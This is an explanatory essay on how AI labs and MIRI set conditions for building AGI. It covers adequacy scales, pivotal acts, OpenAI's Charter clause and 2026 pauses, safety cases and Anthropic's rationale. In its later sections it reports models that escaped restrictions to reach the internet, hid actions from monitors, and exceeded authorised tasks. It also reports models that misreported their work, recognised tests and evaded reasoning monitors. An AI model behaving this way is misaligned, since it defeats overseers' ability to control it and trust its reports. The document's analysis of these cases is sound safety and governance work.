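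Research closure means keeping code, designs and important ideas inside the project. It is adequate if everyone on the project agrees with the secrecy and information goes only to the people who need it. A closed team within an otherwise open organisation rates "improving".

Adequate operational security requires that a major government could not steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort. The project screens staff as governments do for security clearances, and it runs the AGI in a guarded room on computers with no outside connection, rather than on a commercial cloud service. Military-grade security would be better, but Yudkowsky doubted that anyone should seek it, because a state able to provide it would probably not be trustworthy enough to be in charge.

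He was this strict about secrecy because he expected that, for at least a year, the project would have an AGI it could not yet align well enough for a pivotal act. Anyone who obtained the code during that time could remove its safeguards, run it at full power and destroy the world. He thought a leak of the main ideas might be nearly as bad, since someone could then build a dangerous version with a tenth of the labour.

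A project's commitment to the common good is adequate when its leaders and staff have explicitly adopted something like coherent extrapolated volition as a long-run goal and have enough humility not to carry out every idea that seems good to them. Yudkowsky cared about this because whoever ran the first task AGI would have a veto over everything else anyone did with such systems, including uploading human minds or raising human intelligence. He imagined a universe in which 99.9% of thinking beings have no civil rights because people on Earth once decided that minds running on computers aren't people. He thought this could plausibly be much worse than extinction.

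In a project with the right alignment mindset, the team has realised that building an AGI is mostly a matter of aligning it. The technical leader has proved able to invent deep new safety measures and has practically unlimited authority inside the organisation. The team writes down every assumption that safety depends on, checks whether each one stays true, and builds the least capable AGI that can prevent the next project from destroying the world. Yudkowsky called this dimension "the real killer", because people with ordinary caution may be unable to recognise anyone with more. He also did not think written instructions could make up for the missing skill.

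The last dimension is resources. An adequate project can get things done two years ahead of anyone else, and it is not obvious that competitors could catch up even if they tried. In his opening summary, Yudkowsky asks only for a lead of more than a year, which he grades as "improving" on the detailed scale. In 2017, he considered DeepMind the obvious candidate on this dimension. He thought it might be possible to save the Earth if DeepMind also closed off its research, secured it and somehow acquired the right mindset. He thought OpenAI seemed further behind in several ways.

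The following company is invented, to show how the scale works:

| Dimension | The company | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Command | A contract gives the alignment team control of the code, but two directors think the danger is exaggerated | Improving |
| Closure | One team works in secret with management's approval, while the rest publish freely | Improving |
| Operational security | Staff have passed strict screening, and the system runs offline in a guarded room | Adequate |
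| Common good | The leaders say vaguely that everyone should share in the benefits | Token |
| Alignment mindset | The safety research is sound and original, and managers expect alignment to take some extra effort | Improving |
| Resources | The company is two years ahead and hard to catch | Adequate |

The company fails MIRI's criteria, and more money or better guards would not change that. It could replace the two directors and extend the secrecy to all its staff, but it might not know whom to hire for the alignment mindset. A merger would not help much either, because the combined organisation would get the lower of the two grades on each dimension. If the company joined a project whose staff had only signed confidentiality agreements, its security grade would drop to "improving".

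An outsider could check most of what the scale describes, such as contracts and guards, but not the alignment mindset. In 2017, Yudkowsky thought that getting the mindset right essentially meant trusting either him or Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, although he would not totally rule out a project with Paul Christiano in technical command. He may have been right that the skill was extremely rare, but a board and everyone else the AGI might kill would have had to take his word for it.

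One reader argued that secrecy also leaves fewer people who understand a project well enough to say that it is about to do something stupid. Dai had a similar worry about small teams and wanted thousands of outside reviewers, but higher ratings on the scale require more secrecy. Another reader pointed out that even a very secure project cannot stop its researchers from leaving to start a competitor. In 2022, Bensinger said that no existing project was anywhere near adequate on all six dimensions, and he did not think a secret one could plausibly exist.

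### The bar in "AGI Ruin"

About a week after publishing the scale, Yudkowsky said he would accept a powerful AGI that could carry out a pivotal act with "a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than one billion people", according to *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, a condensed version of his essay. In *AGI Ruin* itself, he describes the basic challenge as getting a significant chance of any survivors at all, and says that anyone who thinks he is asking for a stricter kind of alignment has misread him.

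No regulator would license a power station on these terms, but Yudkowsky could accept them because he expected everyone to die otherwise. To use invented numbers, if the chance of extinction is 95% unless someone performs a pivotal act, an AGI that ends this danger with a 49% chance of killing a billion people is a great improvement. If a worldwide halt could reduce the chance of extinction to 20%, the same AGI would be very hard to justify. The standard also applies only to a system that stops other dangerous projects. A company that took the same risk to sell a better product would not qualify, because the danger from those projects would remain.

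He doubted that anyone could meet even this bar. He believed that "there are no pivotal weak acts", because an AI too weak to do much harm is also too weak to stop every other AI project. The first system strong enough to be useful would therefore be strong enough to kill everyone, and its makers would have to get it right on the first try. He did not consider this impossible in principle. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work.

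*MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an outsider's largely sympathetic account, puts MIRI's estimate of doom at about 99% and stresses how much of it rests on the weaknesses of people and societies, not only on technical difficulty. Even a brilliant team develops rivalries, discovers problems late and cuts corners when somebody is racing it. MIRI's leaders have occasionally said that alignment might turn out to be fairly easy and that people would still be very likely to get it wrong. The account also notes that other experienced researchers, among them Christiano, know the arguments well and have much lower estimates. For them, accepting a 49% chance of a billion deaths might make things worse.

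### Critch's objection to pivotal acts

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thought that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he considers a team that hopes to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. The team might hack into competitors' computers and delete their data, send tiny robots to destroy their chips, run mass media campaigns against them or threaten them. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously recommended plans like this.

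Such a team would have to recruit people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions would not want to work with it. As it grew, its members would know one another less well and start to suspect anyone who sounded like an outsider. If it obtained a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves. Competitors would also hear of the plan from departing staff and have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they would take more risks to finish first. In the race model described earlier, this amounts to greater enmity, which makes every team less careful.

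Critch accepted most of the reasoning behind pivotal acts. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if one group built a safe AGI and the world let all the other projects continue, another would probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denied that the first group therefore had to stop the others itself. Well before it had an AGI, the group would probably have other surprising capabilities, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation. Critch even wanted humanity to develop ways of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, but he did not want AGI companies to plan it.

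In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggested that many states and companies could bring about the change piece by piece. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet would become much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters would physically disable any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI agents. Different countries and firms could design, build and install the parts. He expected the attempt to be safer and more practical than leaving everything to one laboratory, but he did not predict that it would succeed.

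Yudkowsky answered that the proposal sounded less frightening because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such things are. Other readers doubted that the institutions would take part. People who think about pivotal acts usually imagine a world in which most organisations are not worried about AI. One reader said that "humanity should do X" is not a plan.

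This reply is effective against the immune system, which would need a lot of surveillance and force, but less effective against Critch's main objection. A company that secretly plans to attack its competitors frightens them in a way that a treaty does not, even one that provides for force. And the difficulty of persuading governments does not make the alternative easier, since Yudkowsky himself said nobody was close to an AGI that could perform the act safely. In another discussion, a commenter made a simpler point about MIRI's advice that frontier companies should aim for pivotal acts. Such acts require excellent judgement, and the commenter thought those companies' researchers had shown poor judgement by working on more capable AI in the first place.

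Critch believed in 2022 that no successful AI company was planning a pivotal act, though critics have since accused Anthropic of gambling on one.

### MIRI's retreat

In 2017, MIRI started a new research programme that relied more on engineering than its earlier mathematical work did, and from 2018 it kept much of this research confidential. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing on it. Habryka thought the confidential work may have been an attempt to just build an aligned AI. Even if he is right, MIRI only gave up a disappointing line of research and never had to decide against launching a system that seemed ready.

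MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, but by late 2022, according to Bensinger, it still had no organisational plan for solving alignment. It was making sure that any idea with "a tiny scrap of hope" got funding, at MIRI or elsewhere, and was ready to put everything it had into an idea that showed much more hope.

In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on, a shift it had made during 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models of 2022 and 2023, had impressed some of its staff more than they expected and made them less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time. Politicians and the public also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. At a forum in the United States Senate, the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought policy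 work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan it knew of looked worse. At least one person at MIRI disagreed and wanted it to keep a substantial focus on research, partly because they expected to achieve more by persuading decision-makers at AI companies than by hoping for regulation in the next few years.

Yudkowsky and Soares took the same position in their September 2025 book for a general audience, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding would kill everyone, whoever built it, so even a company with good security, a sensible board and excellent intentions should not build one. In 2017, Yudkowsky was still describing a project that he would have wanted people to join.

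### What would have to be true before anyone builds

MIRI wants the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. It does not want the halt to be permanent, and says that giving up superintelligence forever would be an enormous tragedy. In 2024 it stated two conditions for ending the halt. Humanity's knowledge, and its justified confidence in that knowledge, would have to change drastically, and people would have to be able to stop malicious or careless actors from getting hold of the systems. If governments are not ready for a halt, MIRI wants them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or stop the whole field later.

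These conditions take the decision away from the builder, but they don't define how much knowledge would be enough. MIRI expects regulators to have trouble telling when it is safe to continue. To avoid this problem, Soares has proposed that people stop trying to build AGI from scratch and instead work on making humans more intelligent or on emulating human brains in computers. He considers the risks of this work much lower and its success much easier to recognise. He and Yudkowsky both think that humanity, at its current level of ability, should not try to align a superintelligence and should leave the problem to these smarter people.

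Readers of the announcement raised two objections. One was that emulating a brain seems many decades away, while dangerous AI may be only a few years away, so the proposal depends on a very long halt. The other was that an emulated person might not be safe either. Even the kindest human, made superintelligent and left running for what felt like millions of years, could accidentally wipe out everyone else. A defender of the idea suggested emulating many people with different values and improving them all slowly, so that none gets far ahead of the rest.

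## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist

In 2017, Yudkowsky described the AGI project he would have wanted people to join. The next year OpenAI, then a young nonprofit laboratory, promised in its Charter to stop competing with such a project and assist it if one appeared. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development would become a race that left no time for precautions. It said it would try to build safe AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so.

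If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details in separate agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Read literally, the clause does not require the other project to be safer than OpenAI, or even as safe. This makes sense if the race is the main danger, since in the race model described earlier, removing one team usually makes the others more careful. But the Charter also says OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The company therefore competes as hard as it can until the clause is triggered, which helps create the race the clause is supposed to end.

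### What the words leave open

The Charter does not define the aims that make a project "value-aligned". Presumably they are OpenAI's own aims of using AGI for the benefit of all and avoiding uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. Nearly every AI company claims similar aims, so anyone deciding whether a project qualifies would have to look at how it is governed and what it has given up for its principles.

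The Charter's term "safety-conscious" describes an attitude, and a team can worry about safety and still build a dangerous system. The Charter sets no minimum standard, whereas Yudkowsky's scale for AGI projects at least gave examples of adequate security and command.

Whether a project is "close to building AGI" depends on the definition of AGI, which OpenAI gives as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People could argue for years about whether a system meets this definition, for instance if it does office work very well but cannot repair a roof. The words "before we do" are also hard to apply. If OpenAI and a rival each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, the rival has reached the suggested threshold, but it isn't clear that it has done so before OpenAI.

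"Success" could mean building AGI or building it safely. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and a 70% chance that the result is safe if it does. Its chance of success is 60% on the first reading and 42% on the second, so it meets the better-than-even trigger only on the first. OpenAI also said only that this "might" be a "typical" trigger, which leaves the company free to choose another.

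The Charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI itself would assess the other project's values and attention to safety. It would also forecast the project's progress, partly from information that competitors normally keep secret.

### Anthropic as the candidate

In 2026, the obvious candidate for OpenAI's assistance was Anthropic. Its supporters could point to a dispute with the American government as evidence of its values. Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that Anthropic refused in February to give the Trump administration unfettered access to its AI for military use. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI then signed a deal with the Department of War. Losing government business over a principle is better evidence of a company's values than only publishing the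 principle. But the two companies seem to have disagreed about what good values required here, and under the Charter OpenAI would judge Anthropic's values.

There is also a reasonable case that Anthropic is safety-conscious. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. But OpenAI may be unable to confirm that Anthropic is safety-conscious. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that they were making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards. If that is true, OpenAI lacks the evidence it would need to apply its stop-and-assist clause.

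Anthropic was at least level with OpenAI on some measures of capability. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's overall index, compared with 62 for OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Claude and Astra were about equal on the research group Epoch AI's index. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* put Astra 5.5 points ahead of the Claude model on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work.

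None of these scores is a probability of building AGI within two years, and they cover only released models. OpenAI could also argue that it reached AGI first. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, Brockman told reporters that this might be the start of the AGI era, according to Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. If he was right, Anthropic could hardly have come close to AGI "before" OpenAI.

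An outsider could argue in good faith that Anthropic met the first two conditions and was close enough to AGI to meet the third. But nobody could show that the suggested probability had passed 50%, or that Anthropic was ahead in the clause's sense.

At least one writer has called on OpenAI to keep the promise. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an essay which argues that Anthropic qualifies because of its safety-focused culture and its training method, and that OpenAI should surrender the race to it. OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly.

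### The cost of keeping it

OpenAI gave up almost nothing by making the promise in 2018. It created its for-profit subsidiary only in 2019, when Microsoft invested an initial $1 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. By April 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $800 billion, which Desmarais described as on a par with OpenAI. To keep the promise now, OpenAI would have to stop developing its main product and help its closest competitor when both companies expected the greatest rewards. A promise that takes effect when AGI is near will nearly always take effect at such a time.

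OpenAI could fail to recognize that it should assist Anthropic without acting in bad faith. Suppose that neutral experts put the chance of a good outcome at 70% if Anthropic finishes first and 60% if OpenAI does. If OpenAI overrates itself by ten points and underrates Anthropic by ten, it will reverse those figures and keep competing. Anthropic would have to be more than 20 points safer before OpenAI saw any advantage in helping it. The clause does not require this comparison, but it is hard to imagine a board not making it. The history between the companies makes a neutral view less likely. The Star's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report, described their rivalry as bitter and suggested that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without it.

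An independent panel could reduce the bias if OpenAI appointed it well in advance and agreed to share confidential evidence with it. But if OpenAI stopped, Anthropic would still be racing Google, whose model was only two points behind OpenAI's on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's help might give Anthropic a longer lead, which it could use for safety work, but Anthropic would first have to let a competitor's staff into its project. On Yudkowsky's scale, the combined project would get the lower of the two companies' grades for security.

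American antitrust law is a further obstacle because it restricts agreements between competitors not to compete. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from public statements. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) notes the claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers. The suit concerns an alleged slowdown, but an agreement under which OpenAI stopped competing with Anthropic would invite a similar complaint. A unilateral stop should be legally safer, since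 OpenAI can give up a line of business without an agreement with a rival, but the promise to assist would be harder to keep without one.

### The memorandum with California

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised itself as a nonprofit foundation that controls a for-profit public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. California Attorney General (2025) Rob Bonta, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to object and recorded OpenAI's undertakings in a memorandum. One of them is that the new company will publish the Charter, which the memorandum describes as containing "the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". (PBC stands for public benefit corporation.)

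This undertaking binds OpenAI only weakly to the stop-and-assist clause, because its firm commitment is to publish the Charter, which OpenAI can do without ever applying the clause. Bonta could argue that a company that says it "will use" certain principles may not quietly drop one of them. OpenAI could answer that it promised to publish the Charter and has done so. The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to certain actions, including a change to the company's mission, but a change to the Charter is not among them. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and courts in San Francisco would settle any dispute under it.

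Another provision, which may matter more, requires the company's board to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The stop-and-assist clause appears in the Charter under the heading "Long-term safety", so the board would arguably have to decide on it without regard to money. The memorandum also gives the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee the power to halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. The board, when bound by this rule, and the committee are the closest OpenAI has to a disinterested judge, although the nonprofit's directors choose the company's directors and many of them may sit on both boards. The committee's powers cover OpenAI's own models, and nothing in the memorandum directs it to look for a project that OpenAI should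 help.

OpenAI had already shortened the mission statement in its American tax filings. The 2023 version referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity", and the 2024 version dropped the word "safely". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, found that only one sentence remained, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

### The principles of April 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that leave out the promise to step aside. Desmarais compared them with the Charter and concluded that the company would no longer step aside. In the new document, OpenAI acknowledged that it was a much larger force in the world than a few years earlier, and it promised to be open about when and how its principles change. The Charter was still online in mid-August with the clause intact, so an outsider could not be sure which document OpenAI meant to follow.

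OpenAI may have had reasons to omit the promise beyond the burden of keeping it. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described a general shift from AGI towards questions of power. Altman had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the solution is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. On this view, the leading developers would be making a mistake if they united behind one project, however careful, because that project would hold the power. Altman and Brockman similarly said in November that they preferred many successful companies to a race with a sole winner. This argument is the closest OpenAI has come to publicly answering people who want it to honour the clause. It has some force, but it also means that OpenAI now sees the outcome it once promised to bring about as dangerous.

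The principles replace the promise with a new condition. OpenAI expects it may have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to "sufficiently solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems before proceeding further". This could lead to a coordinated pause, but "sufficiently" is as vague as anything in the Charter, and several parties share the duty.

### The pauses of August and September

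OpenAI applied conditions to its own work within a few months. In August, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, developers reward a model for completing tasks well, and OpenAI's models learn much of their behaviour as agents. OpenAI paused because of a security incident during model testing in July and early evidence that the coming GPT-6 Astra might reach "Critical", the level of cyber capability that OpenAI treats as most dangerous. Altman explained that OpenAI had committed to step in when capabilities began to outpace its ability to ensure safety, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

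OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until smaller runs had produced "more evidence of alignment", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It did not say how much more evidence it needed. Monitoring alerts were to reach staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

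That rule was tested on 20 September, when a research model in training got around a restriction meant to keep it offline. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The alarm came in time, but OpenAI seems to have responded much more slowly than the August rule intended. It then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

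OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research systems and found ways to escape and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired those weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved how it monitors and shuts down runs. OpenAI said the tests had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

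The public learned about the repairs on 23 October, three weeks after training had restarted. A day earlier, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. OpenAI had therefore set the condition for resuming, made the repairs and judged them sufficient itself.

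The pauses are still evidence that OpenAI will give up some competitive advantage for safety. Altman and Brockman said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is plausible because the leading models are a few points apart. But pausing for 11 days and then resuming competition is a much smaller sacrifice than the Charter describes.

### Safety cases before training continues

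On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more demanding procedure, in which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

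According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from outside the team responsible for the run would write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the document's argument and independently estimates the risk, and the team would have to reply. The case would then go to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto the run. The Safety and Security Committee would have access to the document, and auditors would see enough to check it. If someone later found a flaw that undermined the safety case, OpenAI would start a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

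The vetoes make a reckless decision less likely. If three reviewers each had, say, a 30% chance of missing a fatal flaw, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. Their mistakes probably would not be independent, because all three would work for OpenAI and read the same evidence. The dissenting report is a sensible attempt to deal with this, although its author would also be a colleague. The proposal also removes some discretion in an emergency, because the system automatically pauses the run if nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time.

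The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines apply to reinforcement learning and do not cover the use of finished models, inside or outside the company. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and it restarted training three days later. Its account of the restart cited security tests and repairs, and press reports do not mention a completed safety case.

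### A shelved model and its successor

On the day it proposed safety cases, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was not the one involved in the September incident. In tests, it sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on both counts (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain said that a model that persists with a hard task is more useful, but also more likely to do something that nobody authorised.

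This was the clearest case in 2026 of OpenAI giving up a product because of an alignment problem. OpenAI applied a standard to a nearly finished model, and the model failed, but OpenAI did not tell the public what the standard was. The Singularity Institute and MIRI never had the opportunity to apply one to a nearly finished model of their own.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained what had changed since July. The company had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It trained frontier models without live internet access and monitored all internal use involving tools. Models had to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. The internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, under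 the oversight of the Safety and Security Committee.

Most of these changes concern the procedures around a model, and the evidence about the new model itself is less reassuring. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, reviews the system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a release. The new Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The first result is awkward for OpenAI, which had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of inaccurate reporting. OpenAI's published comparisons were mostly with GPT-6 Astra, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much the new model improved on GPT-6.1 Astra.

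These results suggest that a model meets OpenAI's bar if it behaves roughly as well as the last one released. That standard weakens as models become more capable, because the same rate of misbehaviour can do more damage. thezvi similarly argued that tests grow more misleading over time, so similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. OpenAI could reply that alignment is only one layer of protection and that it had strengthened the others. That is a fair defence of the release, but it concerns containing a model that may be imperfectly aligned, and it relies on monitoring that the new Astra had become better at evading.

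The new Astra was also OpenAI's first released model to reach "High" for the ability to improve AI, the second-highest level on the company's scale. In September, OpenAI had said that "we should not pursue" fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. It added that the decision must depend on informed democratic choices. The release did not break this commitment, because a model at the "High" level does not improve itself without people. But OpenAI has not said what form the democratic choice would take, or whether it would wait for one if a competitor did not.

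By the end of November, OpenAI was asking for standards that would bind every developer, so that more careful companies would not fall behind. Altman and Brockman proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They wanted to set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A shared measure could also help show which company is closest to AGI, which the Charter left to OpenAI's judgement. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's scores, because it calculates them itself on internal code. OpenAI did not settle who would enforce the thresholds.

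## Anthropic: building at the frontier under its own conditions

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company would build at the frontier but hold a model back if the safeguards were not good enough for what the model could do. This condition depended on Anthropic's own models, whereas OpenAI's Charter made that company's restraint depend on a rival's progress.

### Why a safety company wanted the strongest models

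Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the founding argument. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. In 2019, several founders found that models improve predictably with more computation, and they then led the training of GPT-3. They expected progress to continue and thought there was a more than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade. Anthropic said it might have preferred a transition lasting centuries but had to prepare for the outcome it anticipated.

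Anthropic also believed that nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave well, and that nobody could find out by studying small ones. The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on them is likely to prove it. Paying for access to another company's model would not be enough, because much of this research involves training the model and examining its internal workings.

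This is an argument for having strong models to study, which doesn't require a company to have the strongest model or to sell it. At first, Anthropic acted in line with that distinction. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out a critic's charge that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would continue to avoid pushing the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later described Claude 3 Opus and several successors as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. In the 2023 document, Anthropic promised less than the critic says its leaders did. It wrote that it must make every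 effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but also that excessive caution would leave careful researchers working on outdated systems.

### The race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a separate reason for being at the frontier, which he calls the "race to the top". He says that when a company shows a responsible practice is possible, the people its competitors want to hire, and sometimes customers and the press, push those competitors to copy it. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice.

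Some evidence supports this. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other leading developers followed with their own, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

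But a company can adopt either practice and keep competing. Competitors have much less reason to copy a decision to stop, and the company that stops loses the leading position that made its example influential. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem. He thinks the race to the top works better for a leading company, though he adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for others. He also admits that being ahead accelerates the field.

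In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 document, the independent researcher Matuschak found it troubling that the company did not discuss anyone's incentives. Founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to accelerate, and he thought a claim that they would resist needed a much longer justification. He also asked why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Amodei's account of the recruits partly answers that question but does not address the concern about incentives.

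Anthropic's example can also encourage people to build. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who accepted that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried. He thought this made the company's influence worse, because "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Rob Miles, who was debating him, thought Anthropic was well placed to deal with the safety problem but would have preferred that nobody move towards superintelligence.

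### Three scenarios for how hard alignment is

In 2023 Anthropic did not claim to know how difficult alignment would be, so it described what it would do in three cases.

In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient. These include Constitutional AI and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. The main dangers would then be misuse and social disruption, and Anthropic would help policymakers deal with them.

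In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic expected to be most useful in this scenario, by finding safer ways to train powerful systems and spreading those methods to other developers.

In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people or dictate its values, so "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Anthropic would collect as much evidence of this as possible and warn the world's institutions so that they could prevent anyone from building such systems. If the problem were nearly impossible to solve, Anthropic might instead work on safety research and on halting AI progress in the meantime.

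The difficulty is knowing which scenario is the real one. Anthropic warned that the worst case might look like the best until very powerful systems exist, because a model that deceives its testers and a model that is really aligned could both pass very hard tests. Suppose that the pessimistic scenario has a probability of 20%, and that a model would pass the tests 90% of the time in that scenario and 95% of the time otherwise. After the model passes, the probability of the pessimistic scenario is still

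0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 19%.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Anthropic invested in interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing by looking inside it. Anthropic hoped to use it to tell the two kinds of model apart. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that researchers still understood only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

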